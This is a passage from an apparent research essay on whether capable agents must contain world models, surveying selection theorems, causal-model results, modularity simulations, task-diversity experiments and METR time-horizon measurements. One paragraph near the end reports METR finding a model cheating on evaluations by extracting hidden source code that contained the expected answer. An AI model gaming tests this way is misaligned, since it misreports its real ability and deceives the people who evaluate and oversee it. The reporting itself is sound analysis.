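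Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in one version of the world the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, below the 50% expected from guessing, because conflicting training signals often left it hesitating at the fork. Three kinds of agent with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes. When these agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not identify from their internal activity which version they were in. After they tried one arm and came back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

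This is evidence that ordinary training can find the necessary memory when a task requires it, but the researchers built the world to satisfy their theorem's assumptions, so it doesn't show that tasks usually require it. To recover the transition probabilities themselves, they also had to assume that the agent's memory was good enough to estimate the value of each action for additional "probe" goals, which depend directly on what happens at the next step. Good performance on the original goals doesn't imply that the memory is this good.

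How much an agent must remember also depends on how its possible tasks are related. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers systems that gather information before they know what they will use it for. In the simplest example, a system observes two independent coin tosses, but every future task concerns only the first. If the system also remembers the second, it stores one bit that can never help it. The same bit is added even if the system remembers the first toss imperfectly. Remembering the first toss with an 11% chance of error takes about half a bit, and also remembering the second raises the total to about one and a half.

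How much a system must store depends on how the tasks' answers are related, as well as on how many tasks there are and how hard each one is. Suppose a system will have to answer one of three yes-or-no questions, without knowing in advance which one, and yes and no are equally likely for each. If the three answers are independent, it must store three bits to be sure of answering correctly. If the third question is whether the first two have the same answer, two bits are enough, even though knowing any one answer still doesn't help it predict either of the others. Soltanalian proves a much more general version of this, and shows that a finite memory can be enough for infinitely many tasks if they depend on enough of the same facts. No finite memory is enough if each of those tasks depends on a separate coin toss. These results don't show whether a learning process could efficiently discover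 what the system must store.

### Modules and shared representations

Two of Nayebi's corollaries seem to come closer to agent structure in Wentworth's sense, but they rely on strong assumptions and their conclusions are weaker than they sound.

The first, on modularity, assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about navigation and questions about the battery. It also assumes that each block includes tests where different histories call for opposite confident bets. A system with low regret must then keep the distinctions that each block tests. If navigation makes up 90% of the tests and the battery 10%, the limit on harmful merging is nine times looser for the battery. With an average regret of 0.02 and γ = 0.25, the limits are about 0.07 for navigation and 0.6 for the battery.

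Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". A system that stored its entire history in one undivided list would satisfy it, because the system would never merge anything. The corollary therefore doesn't require separate parts with narrow connections between them. It also assumes the separation between tasks that simulations of modular evolution had to build in.

A related corollary concerns tasks drawn from different "regimes", in which the same question has opposite answers. For instance, a rustle in the grass might usually mean prey in summer and a predator in winter. A capable animal must then keep track of the season, at least when it affects the right response. Nayebi compares such variables to moods, which influence many decisions at once, but makes no claim about feelings. The proof doesn't require a single variable that affects everything, so the animal could store the season separately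 for each decision.

The other corollary is that two capable systems must have equivalent memories, meaning that each one's memory states can be translated into the other's. It has three main assumptions. Both systems must have vanishing regret on the same tests and histories. The tests must be complete, meaning that whenever two histories call for different patterns of confident bets, there is some chance of a test on which the right bets are opposite. Finally, both memories must be minimal, containing only the distinctions that the confident bets require.

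The last assumption matters most. Suppose two robots both remember which junction they are at, and one also remembers the colour of the carpet. They can perform equally well, but nobody could work out the carpet's colour from the first robot's memory. Nayebi connects the result to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the idea that learning pushes different AI systems towards a shared statistical model of reality. The corollary would explain this only for systems that face the same tests and discard everything the tests don't require, and a large network has room to keep a lot of that extra information.

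### How much a single reward requires

Harwood and colleagues ask how much a policy must reveal about its environment if it is optimal for just one reward. In the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions, their formula, n log₂ m, gave about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 free parameters. Those bits identify the best action in each state, but not how likely each result is.

The number of bits is the same for every reward that isn't constant across states, whether the agent maximises its total reward up to a deadline, its discounted reward or its long-run average reward. A reward for reaching one particular state requires as much information as one that ranks all twenty states. This is because in almost every possible environment, each action has at least a tiny chance of leading to any state, so the optimal agent has to know what to do in every state.

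"Almost every" is relative to the calculation's uniform prior, which treats all environments as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that stays the same when we relabel the actions. But real actions usually have familiar effects. If we already know that the accelerator makes a car go faster, we learn less from watching a good driver press it. If an observer could predict the entire policy in advance, seeing it would provide no new information.

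The uniform prior also gives exact ties between actions probability zero. In practice, ties are common. For example, pressing any button on a remote control has the same effect when the batteries are dead. When several actions are equally good, an optimal agent can choose any of them, so we can infer less about the world from its choice.

The result also applies only to policies that are exactly optimal, never act at random, have no memory and see the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry. It could be much less, since an agent might lose almost nothing by choosing badly in a state it rarely visits. The 46 bits are therefore best understood as what perfect performance at one task requires, and real systems may carry much less information and still perform nearly as well.

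### Partial world models

Most systems have several goals but use only some of the actions open to them. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the 2025 theorem for this case in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An "affordance" is a state paired with an action that does what the agent intends in that state. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block when it is next to it, but the same movement fails from across the room. If an agent performs well on long sequences of tasks that use its affordances, its policy must encode the probabilities of those actions' outcomes. The theorem guarantees nothing about actions outside this set.

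The theorem also allows the agent to fail at some tasks. Suppose that for all but a share f of tasks with a depth of up to n, a deterministic agent's probability of success is within ζ of the best possible. The typical scale of the error in the recovered model is then

½ √((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))).

With n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, this is about 0.055. If the agent fails to meet the standard on 5% of tasks, the error for a given transition has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding 0.105. If it fails on 30%, the formula gives no guarantee at this level of error.

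These figures depend on failures being independent across tasks. A robot with a worn gripper is likely to fail at every task that involves a heavy block, and several such failures in a row could ruin the estimate for that action. Trained systems often use the same skills for related tasks, so their failures may well cluster. The theorem replaces the requirement of complete reliability with an assumption about failures that also needs checking. It still requires an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

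Khetarpal and colleagues give a practical reason why a system might do better with a partial model than a full one. A planner looking for the only successful sequence of four actions, with 20 actions available at each step, has 160,000 sequences to consider. If only five of those actions are worth considering at each step, it has 625. In a simulated task with three blocks, a planner that used a language model to predict the results of all its actions never found a rewarded state within its search budget. When the language model first listed the possible actions, the planner succeeded after an average of 2.75 simulations.

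The experiment had only four runs per method, and the researchers described the robot's abilities in the prompts. It shows that a partial model can be more useful than an inaccurate full one. It doesn't test the theorem, since nobody recovered a model from the choices of a competent agent. But it suggests a weakness in the idea that capable systems should tend towards complete world models, because a process that rewards performance may favour partial models if search takes a lot of computation.

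### Does training resemble the tests?

These results make it much more plausible that trained systems meet the conditions. A theorem may still apply to a system that acts at random, sees only part of its environment, ignores most of its possible actions or sometimes fails completely, but no single theorem allows all four. For example, Nayebi's model of transition probabilities requires full observation, and Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem requires a deterministic agent.

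The larger difficulty is that an agent's average regret depends on how we weight the tasks. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments gives every combination of state, action, next state and k the same weight, which no ordinary training process would do. Suppose that bets like those in the theorem make up 1% of an agent's training tasks, and that its average regret in training is 0.02. The agent could fail every bet, because that would add only 0.01 to the average. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.02 on the bets alone, we would need an average regret in training of 0.0002. So we can infer little about what a system must know from its overall training score unless we also know how often its training tested that knowledge.

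Training may test some things very often without anyone intending it to. Whenever an agent must choose between two actions with different chances of success, it faces a version of Nayebi's basic bet. Such choices are very common, so training and evolution plausibly both force systems to get many of them right. But knowing which option is better requires much less than knowing the odds, as the box and the single reward show.

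Some natural tasks test the odds. A trader who can buy insurance at a different price every year has to decide each time whether the risk is above or below some level, which is very close to choosing between the box and the lotteries. Learning to predict text is a similar task. Training penalises a language model more the less probability it gave to the word that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Nobody chose this penalty to satisfy a selection theorem, but it tests predictions about what somebody will write next, which aren't necessarily predictions about what would follow from the system's own actions.

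If the middle position is right, it also limits what an observer can conclude from good performance. Part of the original appeal of the agent structure problem was that structure would let us predict how a system behaves in new situations. A theorem that forces only the distinctions in the tests can support such predictions when the new task depends on the same facts. In a fully observed environment, for instance, an agent with accurate probabilities for every transition has the information to pursue any new goal there. But if the new task depends on a distinction that is, in Nayebi's words, "never tested by the goals", we can't infer from the theorem whether the system has learned it.

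The theorems give only a minimum, so optimists can argue that a learned system may have more structure than its tasks test. A general model might be easier to learn than just the distinctions those tasks require. Whether this happens depends on the learning process, and the proofs in this section deliberately make no assumptions about how a system came to perform well. They do narrow the question of naturalness to which distinctions real environments and goals test, how often they test them, and how much a mistake matters.

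## Whether environments and goals are varied enough

Optimists and sceptics can agree that simple rules are enough in a simple, unchanging world, as wall-following is in a maze without loops. They disagree about whether training and evolution supply enough variety to make such rules fail. To settle this, we need to know how much variety it takes to force a given structure and how much variety learned systems encounter.

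Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, state a level of variety that would be enough to force one kind of structure. Their agent has a single goal and must pursue it in many altered versions of its environment. If its regret is low in all of them, its policy must encode a causal model, which predicts what happens when something changes one part of the environment from outside. (They measure regret as the difference between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one, not as a ratio.)

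### Why a changed environment demands more knowledge

Suppose a robot works in a room with a pump and a fan. Each minute, whatever happened in the minute before, both run with probability 0.45, neither runs with probability 0.45, only the pump runs with probability 0.05, and only the fan runs with probability 0.05. The pump might be driving the fan, with occasional failures, or the fan might be driving the pump, since either arrangement can produce exactly these probabilities.

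As long as nobody interferes with the machines, the robot doesn't need to know which one drives the other. The four figures are the room's transition probabilities, which are enough to plan for any goal there.

Now an engineer holds the pump off. The fan will run only 10% of the time if the pump drives the fan, but half the time if the fan drives the pump. Suppose the robot can take a risky job that earns 1 if the fan stays off and 0 otherwise, or a safe job that always earns 0.7. The risky job earns 0.9 on average in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The wrong choice earns 0.2 less on average in either case, so a robot with regret below 0.2 has to choose as if it knew which machine drives the other.

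Richens and colleagues make the same argument with two abstract variables, X and Y, where X causes Y but almost any transition probabilities would be equally consistent with Y causing X. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment.

An observer can also find out how strongly the pump affects the fan. Suppose the pump does drive the fan. The observer tells the robot that the engineer will force the fan on with probability q, and will otherwise hold the pump off as before. The risky job is now worth 0.9 × (1 − q), so a perfect robot switches to the safe job when q passes 0.22. From the switching point and the two rewards, the observer calculates the chance that the fan runs when the pump is off:

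1 − 0.7/(1 − 0.222) ≈ 0.1.

The general proof uses many mixtures of this kind to recover the direction and strength of every causal relation among the variables that affect the agent's reward, including variables the agent never observes.

The observer's estimate is less accurate if the robot is imperfect. A robot with regret of up to 0.01 might switch a little early or late, which would put the estimate between about 0.09 and 0.11. With regret of up to 0.05, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.16. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows roughly in proportion to regret when regret is small, though the recovered model may omit the weakest causal relations.

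The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions depend on exact coincidences, which have probability zero if we pick the environment's parameters at random. For example, a pump might make the fan's speed more variable without changing its average, while the robot's reward depends only on the average. The robot's best choice would then be the same whatever the pump did, so we couldn't infer the connection between the pump and the fan from the robot's choices.

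### How much variety the theorem requires

Richens and Everitt assume low regret under every mixture of "local" changes. A local change alters one variable by a rule that doesn't refer to any other variable, such as forcing a switch on, reversing it, or moving an object two metres to the left. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, reversed, forced to "yes" or forced to "no", so twenty such variables have 4²⁰ combinations of these options, more than a trillion, not counting mixtures.

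No real system is likely to be reliable under all of these changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. Good doctors manage this for many treatments, but not for every conceivable change to the human body. Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have part of the causal model. If they are right, the amount of structure depends on the amount of variety, as the middle position holds.

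The agent is told exactly what has changed, which real systems often are not. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an agent that has to work out the change for itself faces a harder problem and so needs at least the same knowledge. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how to build a planner for this harder problem that tracks probabilities for both the current state and the version of the environment it is in. The paper does not claim that every capable agent contains such a planner.

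A more serious limitation is that the theorem only covers decisions that affect the reward directly, not by changing the environment. This includes diagnosing a patient or betting on a fan, but not steering the world towards an outcome, which is what the agent structure problem is about. Richens and Everitt think the restriction only simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a later paper whose title claims that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions influence the environment.

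On the other hand, Richens and Everitt show that a single goal can require a full causal model if the environment varies enough. The agent then also has the information to pursue any other goal that depends on the same variables. In the calculation by Harwood and colleagues, which used a single environment, a policy that was optimal for a single reward carried about a fortieth of a bit of information per transition probability. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, so varied environments could make up for the lack of varied goals in evolution.

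An agent also needs variety in training to learn to adapt. If nobody ever touches the pump or the fan, the robot can't learn which drives the other just by watching, unless it can rely on some further assumption about how machines work. Richens and Everitt therefore warn that an incentive to learn a causal model isn't enough for an agent to learn one.

### Evolution under changing goals

Biologists have tested the effect of variety on a different kind of structure, the division of a system into modules. Kashtan and Alon (2005) simulated the evolution of small networks towards goals that changed over time. One of their tasks uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Every so many generations, the goal switches between detecting whether there is an object on both sides and detecting whether there is an object on either side. Recognising an object on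 each side is useful for both goals, and only the way to combine the results changes.

Under these "modularly varying goals", networks evolved a separate module for each sub-goal, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules whenever the goal changed. With a constant goal, simulations usually produce non-modular networks. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter et al., 2007), even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its fitness and reduce its modularity.

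Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated changes guide the population to a region where good networks for all the goals lie close together (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming). This resembles Wentworth's argument that selection favours designs it can reach and keep through small changes. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later solved a simple version of the process exactly in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Their model helps explain why modules appear quickly and why evolution can be much faster under varying goals than under a constant one.

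But the experimenters chose goals with shared sub-problems, much as Nayebi's corollary on modularity assumes separate blocks of tasks. Parter and colleagues looked for the effect in nature by comparing the metabolic networks of bacteria, in which chemicals are linked by reactions, and reported that bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular networks. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the comparison for 115 species, using the same six habitat classes, which range from living only with a host to living in soil. He also found a positive correlation (0.31) when he used an early version of the database of metabolic reactions, but with an updated version the correlation was −0.03.

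In the median species, the update increased the number of chemicals in the network by 48% and the number of links by 62%. Takemoto suspects that the additions affected the species differently. In bacteria from variable habitats, new links tended to join chemicals that were already in the network, which blurred the boundaries between modules. In bacteria from the narrowest habitats, new links more often belonged to new pathways. He does not rule out an effect of habitat, and thinks the six classes may be a poor measure of how much an environment varies. Still, the best-known evidence for the effect in nature seems to have come from incomplete data.

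Simulations don't always produce the effect either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts and parasites that evolve against each other, so that the best pattern of gene activity kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the pattern alternated. Instead, the networks became sensitive to mutation, so a lineage could keep up with its opponents by mutating. This bears on Edouard Harris's suggestion that competitors supply the variety that forces structure, because the variety here shaped how lineages evolved but did not make individual networks more modular.

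The timing of the variety may explain part of the difference. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010), a single set of genes had to produce several patterns of activity under different conditions, as it does in the cells of different organs, and to add new patterns without destroying the old ones. Modules evolved without any change in the goals over time. A lineage that meets one goal at a time can adapt to each and forget the last, but an individual that has to meet several goals in its own lifetime can't. A language model that learns many tasks in the same period of training, and has to keep them all, is more like the individual. The two simulations also represented genes and disturbances differently, so we can't attribute the different results to timing alone.

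### Modules without varied goals

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that networks can become modular without varied goals. They used the same retina and kept the goal fixed for 25,000 generations. In one set of 50 trials, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

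They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number we would expect by chance. For example, two triangles joined by a single link have a Q of about 0.36. The results were as follows:

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and a cost on connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
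| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt when the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side" | 3 with a cost, 65 without | |
| Generations needed for the opposite change | 12 with a cost, 222.5 without | |

The adaptation times come from further trials with networks that already performed perfectly. Modules made it much easier to adapt to a new goal, even though changing goals had not produced them.

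Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of modularity and connection penalty, and found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, from non-modular to modular. Good performance on this task therefore didn't require modules, and selection for performance alone didn't favour them. The perfect networks with the lowest penalty were modular, so penalising connections pushed the population towards modularity. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found the same for hierarchical networks, in which modules contain smaller modules. Without a penalty on connections, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

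These results give optimists a natural cause of modularity. Clune and colleagues cite evidence that nervous systems keep their wiring short, since connections take material and energy to build and run. They are less sure how far the same constraint applies to networks of genes or chemicals. Networks on a computer have no such constraint unless their developers add a penalty for connections or training itself favours simple solutions.

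However, the results weaken the argument from variety. A penalty on connections in an unchanging environment produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective. It even produced some modularity on a task with no separate parts, where the network had to judge all eight pixels together. We therefore can't infer from an organism's modules that its environment varied in a modular way. Clune and colleagues add that nobody knows how many natural environments vary like this, or whether they change often enough to matter. The two causes can work together, though, since networks with both varying goals and a connection penalty were the most modular.

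None of these networks is an agent in Wentworth's sense. A network that classifies patterns on a retina has no plans and no model of the consequences of its actions, so the experiments are evidence only about whether selection produces separate parts.

### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising

With neural networks, researchers can control the exact number of training tasks. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on problems in which a hidden rule turns inputs into outputs. The network receives examples of the rule and has to predict the next output. Its parameters stay fixed during this process, so it has to infer the rule from the examples.

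A network can do this by a general method or by memorising the training rules. Suppose each rule multiplies the input by some number, and the training tasks used only the multipliers 1, 2 and 5. The network is then given two examples, in which 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6, and has to predict what 3 becomes. A general method works out from the examples that the multiplier is 3 and predicts 9. A memorising method picks whichever of 1, 2 and 5 fits the examples best, which is 2, and predicts about 6.

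With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' errors closely matched those of the memorising method, and they couldn't solve new tasks. Above about 2,900 tasks, they learned in much the same way as a network with an unlimited supply of tasks, and could solve new ones. Training for two million steps instead of 500,000 gave similar learning curves for the same number of tasks, so longer training didn't make up for a lack of variety in the tasks.

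This is the clearest evidence that variety can change what a network learns. It also supports optimism about meeting the requirement in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which is good performance across an enormous set of changes. A network may need to train on only a small sample of those changes. Here, a few thousand tasks were enough for the network to handle new tasks from an unlimited supply.

But good training performance did not force the general method. If every multiplier in training is 1, 2 or 5, a memoriser can often identify the right one from a single noisy example, while the general method needs several examples to get equally close. The memoriser therefore gets the best possible training score. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the network can solve new tasks only if it departs from the best method for its training tasks. A selection theorem about optimal performance in training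 would predict a memoriser, but the network learned the general method.

The explanation must therefore lie partly in how networks learn. One possibility is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memoriser has to store every task, so its list grows with the number of tasks, while the general method stays the same size. The list's advantage in accuracy also shrinks as tasks are added. With 1,001 training multipliers, one at every hundredth from 0 to 10, choosing the nearest one is hardly more accurate than estimating the multiplier directly. This explanation works only if training prefers the simpler method when the two perform about equally well.

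*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) finds the same two methods in three settings, so they aren't limited to regression. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next draw from the previous ones. A memorising network predicts as if the urn were one of those from training, while a generalising network predicts as if it could have any mix that the process generating the urns could produce.

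The new tasks in these experiments always come from the same family as the training tasks. A network that has learned to estimate any multiplier may still be unable to handle a curve, no matter how many multipliers it trained on. The threshold of 2,900 comes from one small experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how many environments an agent needs.

### Variety in the training of language agents

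Developers now work hard to widen the range of environments in which they train agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a language model that simulates environments for other models. When an agent types a command or presses a button, the simulator predicts what the computer or phone will show next. The team trained the simulator on more than ten million records of interactions in seven domains: web search, software engineering, computer terminals, Android phones, websites, desktop operating systems, and a standard interface for calling software tools. The team then used it to train agents in about 4,000 simulated environments, and reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone.

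Some of the simulated environments contain deliberate disturbances. The simulator might run a computer with an almost full disk, so that an installation downloads normally and then fails, or return only part of the information an agent asked for. These closely resemble the changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem, where something outside the agent alters one part of the environment and the rest responds. The developers introduce them to make agents more capable, not to satisfy a proof, so the variety counts as naturally occurring by the test set out earlier.

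The number of environments is a poor measure of how varied they are. The multipliers in a regression experiment can all be independent, but 4,000 simulated computers share most of their workings, including files, commands and error messages. An agent might learn these shared workings well and still have met few different causal relations. All seven domains are also software, where an agent can often undo a mistake and try again.

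A simulator is also useful only where it is accurate. Its training records contain the results of certain actions by agents, but not of every disturbance a developer might ask it to simulate. If it incorrectly predicts how a nearly full disk affects a program, an agent trained on that prediction will learn a causal relation that doesn't exist.

The Qwen Team goes further and trains some agents to predict the next state of their environment before training them to act. It reports that this improves performance on seven benchmarks, and cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as evidence that general agents need world models. If researchers found a world model inside one of these agents, they couldn't conclude that the variety of its tasks had produced it, because the developers had directly trained the agent to predict its environment.

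### Changing only the variety

Existing experiments don't isolate the effect of variety on internal structure. Clune and colleagues examined the wiring of their networks, but in their main comparison they changed the penalty for connections. Raventós and colleagues changed the number of tasks, but their evidence for the two methods comes from the networks' errors. Takemoto compared species that differ in many ways besides their habitats.

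A better experiment would train copies of the same network for the same number of steps on the same amount of experience. One copy would train in a single version of an environment, and the others would divide their training among ten, a hundred or a thousand versions. The researchers would not penalise connections or train any copy to predict its environment. They would then look inside each network and compare copies that perform equally well on the tasks they share.

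In the room with the pump and the fan, researchers could look for internal activity that represents each machine and alter it directly. If a network has learned that the pump drives the fan, altering its representation of the pump should change its predictions about the fan, but altering its representation of the fan should not affect its predictions about the pump. On the middle position, this asymmetry should appear only for the machines that training disturbed. Wentworth's view would gain support if, beyond some level of variety, networks used the same organised model for machines that training had never disturbed, in an environment regular enough to make this possible. If networks made good choices in every version but still lacked this organisation, variety would have forced them to carry the information but not to organise it in this way.

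## Whether trained agents are reliable enough over long tasks

An agent trained in very varied environments may still make too many mistakes for the 2025 theorem to apply. The theorem requires regret to stay below some level on every goal up to a large depth, and one mistake can make an agent fail a long goal. So we need to know how reliable trained agents are as goals get deeper, and how much of the theorem's conclusion still holds when they don't meet this requirement.

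### Small agents that sometimes failed completely

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on records of a random policy acting in this environment for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents trained on ten different records for each length. They then tried to recover the transition probabilities from each agent's choices between a run of successes and a run of failures, with runs of up to 600.

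Although every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, the recovered models were fairly accurate. These are some of the average errors:

| Greatest depth of the questions | Record of 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret at or below 0.04.

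Asking the same agent deeper questions made little difference beyond a depth of 50. Giving agents records of experience twenty times as long reduced the error by a factor of five, close to the √20 ≈ 4.5 we would expect from ordinary sampling error. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from what the agents had failed to learn, not from how they were questioned.

An error of 0.031 would be small if the average covered only the possible results of an action, since those had an average probability of at least 0.2. If the average also included all the impossible results, guessing zero every time would give an error of only 0.05.

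The choice of goals may explain why complete failures did so little damage. On some goals, a small error in an agent's estimate can bring its regret close to 1, while on others that takes a large error. Suppose the true chance of a basket is 0.52 and a robot estimates it at 0.495. If it has to choose between 50 baskets in a row and 50 misses in a row, it will choose the misses. Its chance of success is then (0.48/0.52)⁵⁰, or about 2%, of the best possible, so its regret is about 0.98 even though its estimate is off by only 0.025. In the original throwing game with 50 throws, the same robot would make the wrong choice at only one value of k, with a regret of about 0.2.

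A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the agents were model-based, meaning the researchers built them to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that a model can leave clear traces in behaviour, despite some complete failures. But it can't show that good performance forces an agent to have a model, because these agents would have had one however badly they performed. It also provides little evidence about large networks that learn to act without a built-in model.

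### How errors compound

Small failure rates add up over long goals. Suppose that the best policy always succeeds, and that an agent completes each sub-goal with probability r. At depth n it succeeds with probability rⁿ, so 1 − δ in the theorem's bound is equal to rⁿ. For a transition with P = 0.5, this gives:

| Reliability per sub-goal | Success at depth 51 | Bound on the error at depth 51 | Depth with the tightest bound | Bound at that depth |
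|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | above 1 | 11 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.13 | 101 | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.10 | 1,001 | 0.04 |

At 90% reliability, the theorem's error bound is above 1 at depth 51, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Even at the best depth, the bound allows an error of up to 0.4.

Deeper goals tighten the bound as long as regret stays the same. But if an agent fails at a constant rate per sub-goal, regret rises with depth, and beyond a depth of about one over the failure rate, the added regret outweighs the benefit of deeper goals. For an agent that is 99% reliable on each sub-goal, the bound can't guarantee an error much below 0.12 at any depth. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the agent could fail at only about one sub-goal in 14,000.

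Cifuentes's version of the theorem sets a stricter limit for agents that act at random, as language models usually do when they sample their outputs. Their regret must be below one half. An agent with 99% reliability meets this requirement up to a depth of 68, and an agent with 90% reliability only up to a depth of 6.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the failure rate is the same on every goal. An agent that always succeeds at 60% of goals and never at the rest has the same average success as the agent with 99% reliability at depth 51, but its worst-case regret is 1, which makes the bound infinite. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can have a higher success rate on long goals than the table shows.

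Most long tasks also leave less room for error than the goals in the proof, which require good judgement only at the first step. An agent could therefore be bad at long projects and still satisfy the part of the condition that the proof uses, if it judges the odds well and keeps going. Another agent could be good at long projects but judge the odds badly.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of reliability on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates success to task length.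 The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success.

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), using figures from METR's report, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post, gives 50% horizons of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

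Measurements of the best models are now less certain. After METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, the suite still had only 31 tasks estimated to take a human at least eight hours, though this was more than double the previous number. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models approach the limits of the suite. Correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

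*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also includes more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

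### Failures that cluster

We can use such figures to check the assumptions behind the compounding calculation. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of failing in every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. Its actual 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so it failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

On long tasks, by contrast, agents succeed more often than they would if errors compounded at a constant rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. At a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the agents would complete about 21% of tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI's estimate is 35%. In March, its estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks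 and 13% for the longer ones, while squaring would have given 5%.

Both differences make sense if some tasks are much harder for the agents than others of the same length. The agents would then fail at some short tasks because they can't do them at all, and succeed at many long ones because they find every step easy. OpenAI's figures also suggest this. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

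METR gives more direct evidence. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

If a skilled human can do the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, GPT-5's regret on them is 1, so the theorem's worst-case bound can't hold for any family of goals that includes them. The same applies to newer models on the task of designing useful evaluations, assuming METR's researchers can do it. Longer time horizons don't remove this problem unless the complete failures also disappear.

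A regret figure also depends on what counts as success. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated that cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This behaviour, which requires knowledge of the testing software, is a success if the goal is to pass the test and a failure if the goal is to solve the problem.

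### Why working time is not goal depth

The time a human needs for a task is a poor guide to how many sub-goals the task has. An hour's work might consist of 200 routine steps, or one difficult idea and a line of code. Two people could also divide the same task into different numbers of sub-goals.

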